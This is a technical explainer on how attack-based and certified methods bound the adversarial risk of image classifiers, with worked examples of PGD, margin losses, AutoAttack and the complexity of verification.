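# Attack-based and certified robustness evaluation as approximations of adversarial risk

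## Adversarial risk and its two approximations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. People often cannot tell the altered photograph from the original. Neural networks that make few mistakes on ordinary photographs can fail on nearly all of them after such changes. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier demonstrations of the same weakness in malware detection, robotics and language processing.

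Adversarial risk is a model's average loss when an adversary may replace each input with the worst version of it within some permitted set. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible for a modern neural network, so evaluators use attacks to estimate it from below and certificates to estimate it from above. An attack is a search for permitted alterations that fool the model. The search can miss some, so the risk it finds is never above the true risk. A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of a given input changes the model's answer. Counting every input without a proof as a failure gives an estimate that is never below the true risk, but it can be too high because proofs are hard to find even for inputs that are safe.

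### Norms and perturbation sets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. An altered image is another list of the same length, and a norm turns the difference between the two lists into a single distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

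The L∞, L2 and L1 distances for the same change can differ greatly. Changing one colour value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in all three norms. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, which nobody would notice, gives 0.01 in L∞, about 0.55 in L2 and about 31 in L1.

The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains the changed versions of x that the adversary may use. It is usually a ball containing every valid image within some distance ε of x in a stated norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale. The ball stands in for the set people care about, the images that look the same as x, because nobody can write that set down. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count this substitution as the first of three errors in any robustness evaluation,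 because a slightly rotated photograph can look the same to a person and still lie far outside the ball. Everything below takes the perturbation set as given.

### Three risks

Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of x, and ℓ a loss that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Writing E for the average over the data distribution, Uesato and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

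- Expected risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]
- Adversarial risk = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]
- Worst-case risk = max over every (x, y) that the distribution can produce of ℓ(f(x), y)

Ordinary testing estimates expected risk, which under the 0-1 loss is the error rate. An engineer would like to know the worst-case risk of a system in which a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, but worst-case risk is nearly useless as a measurement. Finding it requires searching the whole input space and knowing the correct label for every input, which is what the model is supposed to learn. Under the 0-1 loss, worst-case risk is also always either 0 or 1, so a model that errs on one possible input in a billion scores 1, the same as a model that is always wrong.

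Adversarial risk is a compromise that restricts the search to inputs near a labeled example, where the label should still hold.

Adversarial risk is also a lower bound on the worst-case risk, M. Uesato and colleagues admit into the neighbourhood of x only points that the data distribution can itself produce, and they want ε small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout. Every candidate x′ is then an ordinary input with its ordinary label, so the loss there is at most M. The inner maximum is therefore at most M for each x, and so is its average, the adversarial risk. Adversarial risk is in turn at least the expected risk, because x belongs to its own perturbation set and the inner maximum is therefore at least the loss at x.

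That argument depends on the restriction to producible inputs. In practice, attacks and verifiers range over the whole ball, including faintly speckled images that no camera would take, and the adversarial risk over this larger set can exceed the worst-case risk defined above.

### Why the inner maximum is hard

Estimating the average in the definition is routine. The trouble lies in the maximum inside it.

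The 0-1 loss gives attackers no slope to follow, because it stays at 0 until the label flips and then jumps to 1. Attackers therefore maximize a smoother quantity, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. For a neural network, this quantity is a non-convex function of the input with many separate peaks, and reaching the top of one doesn't rule out a higher one elsewhere. Exhaustive search is infeasible because the L∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, or about 10^925, and the worst point need not be a corner.

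Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and off, the network is a linear function, and finding its maximum over an L∞ or L1 ball is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) make the same observation about networks with no ReLU units. But if k units could each be on or off, there are up to 2^k patterns.

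There is good reason to think that no method avoids this explosion in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues introduced an exact verifier and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a damaging input in a given region is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The opposite task, establishing that no damaging input exists, is co-NP-complete, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for several notions of robustness. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is this hard even for networks with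 a single hidden layer and a single output.

A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the hardness comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-complete problem. The corresponding network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 to 1, and four ReLU units per clause. Soltanalian proves that the network's maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise this maximum, since rounding each of them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that could decide whether the output ever reaches m/3 would therefore also decide whether the formula has a solution. The region it has to search is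 an ordinary L∞ ball with centre (½, …, ½) and radius ½.

Exact verification remains hard even when a network's weights are slightly randomized. When Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, no exact method is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Approximation is not much easier. Weng and colleagues proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, unless P = NP, no fast method for the L1 norm can guarantee a certified radius (the distance within which a proof holds) within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance for a network of n neurons.

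All of this concerns the hardest networks of each size, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. Whether P equals NP is also still open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects that it does not, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that solvers could still handle the cases people care about perfectly well.

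Verifiers can finish most robustness checks on some networks trained to make proofs easier, though some checks still time out. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran an exact verifier on one such CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, and it hit its time limit on only 0.31 percent of the images. In another of their networks, with 48,064 units, an average of only about 312 could switch on or off within the perturbation set. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 60,000 robustness checks on six networks that were also trained to be easy to verify. A leading verifier failed to finish 2,994 of these checks in 1,000 seconds each, including 14.33 percent of those on one network.

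### The chain of accuracies

Fix one model, one perturbation set and one list of test images, and use the 0-1 loss. Four scores then stand in a definite order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the model labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a given attack has searched for a perturbation that causes an error. True robust accuracy is the share for which the model labels every point in the perturbation set correctly, and it equals one minus the adversarial risk on these images. Certified accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted perturbation changes the label.

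Each inequality holds because one group of images lies inside another. If a valid proof covers an image, no point in its perturbation set fools the model, so the image is truly robust. If an image is truly robust, no attack that stays within the perturbation set can break it, so it survives. If an image survives, the model must classify the unaltered image correctly, because that image is also in the set and an evaluator counts mislabelling it as a failure. Dividing the number of images in each group by the total gives the chain. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the same order for the loss, where an attack under-approximates the inner maximum and a verifier over-approximates it.

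The first inequality holds only if the proofs are valid, and verifiers can make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, though the winner returned only one. The second inequality holds only if the attack stays strictly inside the set. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove an image safe while another reported a successful attack on it, without either being wrong. Ladner and colleagues now require the altered input to satisfy the original constraints exactly. Both inequalities apply to a single model, so the certified score of one model can be higher or lower than the attacked score of another.

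Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the exact share of robust images, while many other papers use the same term for the accuracy measured under an attack.

### One hundred images

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack makes the model mislabel 30 of those 90, and a verifier proves 40 of the remaining 60 safe. The other 20 are undecided because the attack failed on them but the verifier did not prove them safe.

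| Outcome | Images | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 10 | No |
| Broken by the attack | 30 | No |
| Undecided | 20 | Unknown |
| Proved safe | 40 | Yes |

Clean accuracy is 0.90, attacked accuracy 0.60 and certified accuracy 0.40. At least 40 images fail: the 10 misclassified without an attack and the 30 misclassified only under attack. At most 60 fail, if the 20 undecided images do too. The adversarial risk on these images therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The true robust accuracy, which is one minus this risk, happens to lie between the same two numbers.

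The width of the bracket equals the undecided share. A stronger attack can raise the lower end by breaking some of the 20, and a stronger verifier can lower the upper end by proving some of them safe. With the attack alone, the evaluator would know only that the risk is at least 0.40, and with the verifier's 40 proofs alone, only that it lies between 0.10 and 0.60. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search missed an adversarial example, and that a loose certificate may fail on a robust model. All 20 could therefore be safe, or none, so nothing supports reporting the midpoint of 0.50.

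The gap between the lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from proofs varies widely. For one classifier of handwritten digits (from MNIST, another standard image collection) with ε = 0.1 in L∞, a strong attack found damaging changes for 4.11 percent of the test images, and the best earlier proofs put the adversarial risk at no more than 5.82 percent. Tjeng and colleagues then settled every image and found that the risk was 4.38 percent. For another digit classifier, their verifier ran out of time on so many images that the risk could be anywhere from 14.36 to 30.81 percent.

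*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. A network trained to be certifiable had 78.82 percent clean, 67.69 percent attacked and 64.41 percent certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. A network of the same design trained only against attacks had 88.67 percent clean, 72.41 percent attacked and about zero certified accuracy. The verifier could prove almost nothing about this second network, so its low certified score does not show that it is fragile, and its true robust accuracy may lie anywhere below 72.41 percent.

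### Linear classifiers, where the bounds meet

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum takes a line of algebra. With two classes, the classifier computes a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the score. Suppose a correctly classified image has a positive score, and the adversary can change each coordinate by at most ε. Changing coordinate i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the adversary lowers the score most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The image is safe if its original score is larger than this drop.

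The L∞ distance from the image to the decision boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the L2 distance, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

With weights (3, −4) and a score of 1.4, the distance is 1.4/7 = 0.2 in L∞ and 1.4/5 = 0.28 in L2. At ε = 0.1 in L∞ the worst score is 0.7, still positive, and that calculation is a certificate. At ε = 0.25 the worst score is −0.35, and the move that produces it, (−0.25, +0.25), is a successful attack. The same calculation does both jobs, so no image stays undecided and the attacked and certified accuracies are equal. (If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the adversary pushes each coordinate as far as it may go, and the answer is still exact.)

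Handling more classes takes little extra work because the gap between each wrong class's score and the right one's is still linear, so it is enough to check the wrong classes one at a time. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) prove in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that an attack which does this always finds the worst point in a convex perturbation set when the model is linear.

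Even here, a less careful attack misses some breakable inputs. The usual method starts at a random point and moves towards whichever wrong class scores highest there. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, it broke only 96.16 percent of the breakable inputs when it had two attempts. It sometimes moved towards a wrong class that could not outscore the correct class anywhere in the set.

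### Sampling error

The bracket from 0.40 to 0.60 in the 100-image example applies only to those 100 images. Adversarial risk is an average over the whole data distribution, so estimating it from a finite test set adds sampling error. If a share p of n randomly drawn images passes a test, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 500 images and 1 point for 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. For 100 images it is nearly 10 points, so the bracket for the whole distribution widens to roughly 0.30 to 0.70.

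Some evaluations in this field use small samples because each proof can take so long. The certified accuracy of "about zero" for the attack-trained CIFAR-10 network is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could settle in 1,000 seconds. If the ten images are treated as a random sample, this result alone rules out only certified accuracies above about 26 percent.

Testing on more images reduces the sampling error but does not narrow the bracket. With 10,000 images instead of 100, about a fifth would still be undecided. Uesato and colleagues explain that the loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, whereas the loss under an attack is biased downwards as an estimate of adversarial risk, by an amount they call the model's obscurity to that attack. In one of their evaluations, this bias was far larger than the sampling error. On 1,000 random images from ImageNet,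 a large photograph collection, a defence that randomly resizes and pads its inputs kept 36 percent accuracy, with a margin of error of 3 points, against the attack its designers had used. A better attack reduced its accuracy to 1 percent.

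## How an attack bounds the risk from below

Most of the effort in designing attacks goes into tightening the lower bound they place on adversarial risk. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), and many stronger attacks are variations on it.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a loss with respect to an input lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input rises. Computing it takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the input, and one backward pass, which traces the result back to the input. PGD repeats that computation many times. In the general form that Gowal and colleagues give, it runs as follows:

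1. Pick a random point in the perturbation set S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Take a step of size α in a direction that raises the loss.
4. If the step has left S(x), move to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Check the label. If it is wrong, stop and record a success. Otherwise go back to 2, for up to K steps.
6. If K steps bring no success, restart from a new random point, up to a fixed number of restarts.

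For the L∞ norm, the usual update is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj[ xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ]

where ∇L is the gradient and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is exactly 0). Every coordinate therefore moves by the full α, and the projection just clips any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value or out of the valid pixel range. For L2, attackers usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Despite the name, the method climbs the loss; "descent" is a holdover from training, where the aim is to lower it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

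A three-class network that Xia and colleagues use for another purpose is small enough to attack by hand. It has two inputs, u and v, and computes three scores:

- A = 0.2u + 0.8v
- B = 0.9u + 0.4v
- C = 0.3u + 0.9v

Suppose the input is (−0.5, 0), its correct label is A, and ε = 0.3 in L∞. The perturbation set is then the square with u between −0.8 and −0.2 and v between −0.3 and 0.3. The network gives the unaltered input scores of −0.10 for A, −0.45 for B and −0.15 for C, so it labels the input correctly.

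Suppose the attack maximizes the highest wrong score minus the right one, with α = 0.2, and starts at the random point (−0.6, 0.1). The leading wrong class there is C, which trails A by 0.05. The difference C − A equals 0.1u + 0.1v, so its gradient is (0.1, 0.1) and both signs are positive. The first step leads to (−0.4, 0.3), where C trails by only 0.01. The second step leads to (−0.2, 0.5), which is outside the square, so the projection moves it to (−0.2, 0.3). The scores there are 0.20 for A and 0.21 for C, so the network classifies the input as C and the attack succeeds.

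Checking the label at every step matters because a later step can return the search to a point that the model labels correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PGD code in three popular software libraries doesn't check the label during the search and always runs every step.

The result of a PGD attack depends on the user's choice of optimizer, step size and loss. Gowal and colleagues found that the common recipe, sign steps of about ε/10 with the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. Their usual starting point is Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each coordinate, with a step size that falls tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They warn that these settings also need tuning for each model.

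### Why the bound holds and what tightens it

The maximum of a loss over a set is at least its value at any one point of the set. If x̂ is the point that an attack returns for the input x, then

ℓ(f(x̂), y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)

and averaging both sides over the data keeps the inequality. The argument needs nothing from the attack except that x̂ lies in S(x). An attacker may search with a badly chosen loss, a poor step size or pure guesswork, and the result is still a valid lower bound, as Uesato and colleagues point out for attacks in general. Each success is also a witness that anyone can check: confirm that the altered image is in the perturbation set, run the model once and read off the label.

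If an evaluator keeps every witness, adding steps, restarts or a different attack can never raise attacked accuracy, because the list of broken images can only grow. A longer run on its own can still miss an image that a shorter run broke. Some attacks base their step sizes on the total number of steps, so a 1,000-step run doesn't begin with the same moves as a 100-step run. The evaluator therefore has to keep the results of both runs.

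The same reasoning explains why taking the worst result for each image across attacks gives a tighter bound than the best single attack. In the example of 100 images from the previous section, one attack broke 30 of the 90 images the model had labelled correctly, leaving an attacked accuracy of 0.60. Suppose a second attack breaks only 28, for an attacked accuracy of 0.62, including four that the first attack missed. Together the two attacks break 34 images, which lowers attacked accuracy to 0.56.

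Gowal and colleagues combined three variants of PGD in this way on a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had released as a public challenge. The strongest variant left 88.21 percent accuracy at ε = 0.3, and taking the worst result per image left 88.18 percent. The gain is tiny because the variants are similar and each had already used about 1.8 million gradient computations per image. Attacks that work on different principles overlap less in the images they fool. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on one CIFAR-10 defence. The attacks left 69.62, 29.73, 29.10 and 66.77 percent accuracy, and taking the worst result per image left 26.93 percent.

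Extra steps sometimes add nothing. Doldo and colleagues observed that when PGD with a fixed step size fails, it often cycles between the same few points on the edge of the perturbation set. Each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will keep repeating the same steps. Their version stops at the first repeat, which gives exactly the same attacked accuracy with up to 96 percent less computation.

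### The loss that the attack maximizes

Adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss counts errors, but PGD needs a loss with a slope. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers are trained on. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it rises as that probability falls.

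However, an attack can lower the network's confidence in the right answer without making the answer wrong. Suppose PGD again starts from (−0.6, 0.1) on the three-class network, but now maximizes cross-entropy. Class B's score is far behind, but it responds so strongly to the inputs that raising it is the fastest way to lower A's probability. The gradient is about (0.21, −0.06), so the first step leads to (−0.4, −0.1) and the second to the corner of the square at (−0.2, −0.3). The third step leaves the square, and the projection returns it to that corner, where the attack stays.

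| Point | A | B | C | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −0.3), where cross-entropy leads | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.33 | 1.08 | A, correct |
| (−0.2, 0.3), where the margin leads | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 1.02 | C, wrong |

The corner (−0.2, −0.3) has the highest cross-entropy in the square, so the search has reached the maximum and still missed the error. At that corner, the two wrong classes share the remaining probability almost equally, and neither is more probable than A. Restarts help only slowly because the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the square. A run can therefore succeed only if it starts in the small triangle of mislabelled points near (−0.2, 0.3), which covers 1/72 of the area. Even if the attack also checks its starting points, 100 restarts would find the error only about 75 percent of the time.

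An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can select an input the model classifies correctly over one it misclassifies. This cannot happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then always falls as the right class's margin over the wrong one grows. With K classes, a cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees a correct label, since the right class has more than half the probability, and a value above ln K guarantees a wrong one. Values in between, from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, are ambiguous. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows how misleading the loss can be. If the model spreads its probability almost evenly but slightly favours the right class, the label is correct, yet the loss is close to ln K, which grows without limit as classes are added. If the model gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, the label is wrong, but the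 loss is only 0.71.

Xia and colleagues found signs of this in a trained network. When they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, some failed attempts raised cross-entropy as much as successful ones, or more. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the model's confidence was spread over many classes, with none dominant. They call these cases gradient traps. They distinguish three errors in robustness evaluation and think the one caused by an unsuitable loss may be the only one that evaluators can eliminate completely.

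The usual remedy is the margin loss, which the first run on the small network used. It is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so if the perturbation set contains any errors, the point where the loss is highest is one of them. Gowal and colleagues report that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases. Croce and Hein measured a larger difference across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The best general-purpose setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84 percent with cross-entropy and 50.42 percent with the margin loss. Part of that difference comes from cross-entropy's vanishing gradient, a separate weakness that AutoAttack also addresses.

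### One target at a time

The margin loss missed some errors even on linear classifiers because it can steer the search toward a wrong class that cannot outscore the right one. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class t and maximizes the score of t minus the score of the right class. A multi-targeted attack does this for every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any of these searches succeeds. On the small network, the search aimed at B ends at the useless corner (−0.2, −0.3), but the search aimed at C reaches (−0.2, 0.3) from every starting point.

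Gowal and colleagues proved the multi-targeted attack optimal for linear models. It also does well on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, which behave almost linearly near each image. On these networks, a multi-targeted attack with one restart per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. With the same number of gradient computations, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.51 percent, and the multi-targeted attack reduced it to 44.05 percent. On the digit classifier, ordinary PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21 percent, compared with 88.43 percent for the multi-targeted attack. That network is far from linear around its inputs, so using the computations to try more starting points works better than dividing them among targets.

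Robey derives nearly the same algorithm, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), in a different way. For each wrong class, BETA starts from a random perturbation, raises that class's score relative to the right one for a set number of steps, and projects after each step. It then returns the perturbation with the largest final margin. Robey proves that, for any classifier, maximizing this margin over both the class and the perturbation finds an error whenever one exists. BETA therefore avoids the mismatch between losses, but the theorem assumes the exact maximum, and a gradient search of a nonlinear network may stop short of it.

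In Robey's tests on nine strong CIFAR-10 defences, accuracy under BETA with 30 steps and no restarts was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, which runs for many more steps. The largest gap is 17 images in a test set of 10,000. Targeting each class separately with a suitable loss therefore seems to account for most of AutoAttack's strength on models of this kind.

### Searching without gradients

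Some classifiers have no usable gradient, for example because they compress the image with JPEG before labelling it. An attacker can still estimate slopes by trying small changes and watching the output. Uesato and colleagues use a method called SPSA, for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which moves all the coordinates at once:

1. Draw n random directions, each a list of +1s and −1s as long as the input.
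2. For each direction d, evaluate the loss at x + δd and at x − δd, where δ is small.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply the result by d.
4. Average the n results and use the average as the gradient in a PGD step.

On the small network, near (−0.6, 0.1), the margin is 0.1u + 0.1v. The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 0.2, so the gradient estimate is (0.2, 0.2). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 0, so the estimate is (0, 0). The average of the two estimates is (0.1, 0.1), which is the exact gradient. When a network has thousands of inputs, an estimate from a single direction is very noisy, so the attacker has to average over many directions.

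The averaging takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues use up to 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps, or about 1.6 million model evaluations per image unless the attack succeeds early. In a trial on 100 ImageNet images with an undefended network, more directions per step made the attack stronger, with accuracy at 29 percent for 256 directions, 2 percent for 2,048 and zero for 8,192.

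SPSA can attack models that PGD cannot, and it broke several defences that had looked strong against gradient-based attacks. It can also check PGD on ordinary models. Because it measures the effect of finite changes, it may be less affected by small ripples in the loss that make gradients misleading. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, accuracy was 51 percent under SPSA and 47 percent under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 percent of images. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to optimal on such networks. The later multi-targeted results suggest some caution, since they show that ordinary PGD can miss errors for reasons that would also affect a second local search on the same margin loss.

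### AutoAttack

By 2020 many published defences had failed independent tests, often after their designers had tested them using PGD with unsuitable settings. To avoid the need for tuning, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks progress at scheduled points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size was not cut at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. Each update also includes part of the previous one. The user sets only the number of steps.

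One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is almost certain of the right answer. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a tiny gradient can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by accident if it produces very large scores, even though multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes a label. The other version uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores. The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy version reduced accuracy to 79.67 percent, while a targeted form of the DLR version reduced it to 41.16 percent.

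Of the remaining two attacks, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class, rather than the highest loss within a fixed distance. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

| Component | Budget per image | Largest shortfall against the best component |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
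| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 model calls | 70 points |

As the last column shows, three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, but for every model at least one attack worked well, which is why Croce and Hein combined them. Targeted DLR was usually the strongest on photographs, and Square Attack was the strongest on all the digit classifiers.

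Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero. For the one exception, whose designers had run PGD with 180 restarts, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points. These results reflect the defences and evaluation practices of 2018 to 2020, and they are why AutoAttack became the standard test.

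It is less clear that Auto-PGD is much better than plain PGD. Croce and Hein report that, with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models. Doldo and colleagues find that it often performs about the same as fixed-step PGD or worse, and that on ImageNet plain PGD typically comes within one point of the full ensemble. In Croce and Hein's averages, the loss seems to matter more than the step rule. Switching from the best fixed-step version to Auto-PGD, with cross-entropy, lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points, while switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss, with fixed steps, lowered it by 4.42 points.

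### The cost of an evaluation

Researchers usually measure an attack's computation in passes through the model, because running times depend on the hardware. One PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass. A common recommendation is to run at least 1,000 steps. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 steps means up to ten million passes in each direction, as many as in 200 epochs of ordinary training on the 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report that AutoAttack takes up to 7,566 passes per image, counting both directions.

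Most of this computation goes to images that the model never misclassifies. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, and even on defended networks most successes come early. An evaluator can stop attacking an image at its first error but must run the full attack on every image the model keeps classifying correctly, so more robust models take more computation to test.

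Researchers with little computing power run reduced versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, dropped FAB and tested a quarter of the images. The paper argues that attacks usually succeed early on vulnerable images and that FAB posed no threat to its models. The resulting accuracies are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy for the images tested, but they may be looser than the full AutoAttack would give. With 2,500 images, the sampling error is also up to about two percentage points. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions another option, the Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims for reliable estimates with much less computation.

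Scionis and colleagues let the evaluator set a budget of passes per image, then choose a combination of attacks to be as effective as possible within it. Like FAB, these attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. The distance such an attack finds is never below the true minimum, and the image is not robust at any ε equal to or greater than that distance. On 13 defences set aside for testing, the combinations with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 in the L2 norm and eight in L1. With 12,000 passes, they did so on all 13 in L1.

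### What an attacked accuracy supports

An attacked accuracy of 60 percent caps the true robust accuracy on the same images at 60 percent but sets no lower limit. The cap is as certain as the witnesses behind it. (Models that use randomness need more care, since a changed image may fool them on one run and not on the next, and Croce and Hein therefore average over five runs.)

A strong standard attack is less likely to miss many errors, but AutoAttack does not measure how many it has missed. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists the best known accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure for each model. AutoAttack left Madry and colleagues' digit classifier with 88.50 percent accuracy, whereas Gowal and colleagues' search, which used far more computation, had already reached 88.18 percent,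 a difference of 32 images in 10,000. Scionis and colleagues compare each attack with the worst result for each image across a large pool of attacks. This reveals weak attacks, but not errors that every attack in the pool misses.

A model with higher attacked accuracy is also not necessarily more robust than another, since its adversarial examples may just be harder to find. Gowal and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet network with a version that had extra layers for removing noise. The version with the extra layers did better under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack.

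## When attacks fail to find errors that exist

If an attack finds no damaging change to an image, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Designers of defences have often wrongly assumed that none existed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than ten years in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with an attack built for it. Early in this cycle, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded them all.

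### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues measure what an attack misses as the difference between two risks. If L is a model's adversarial risk and L̂(A) is the risk that attack A finds, then

Obscurity to A = L − L̂(A)

Under the 0-1 loss, a model's obscurity to an attack A is the share of inputs that some permitted change would make the model misclassify, but for which A finds no such change. It can't be negative, because A only returns points in the perturbation set. It depends on the attack as well as the model, so the same model can have high obscurity to a weak attack and almost none to a strong one. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if its obscurity to some computationally feasible attack is low.

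Unlike the sampling error of an ordinary test, obscurity has a known direction but an unknown size. Its size can't be calculated from the attack's result alone, because the calculation also requires L, which the attack was meant to estimate.

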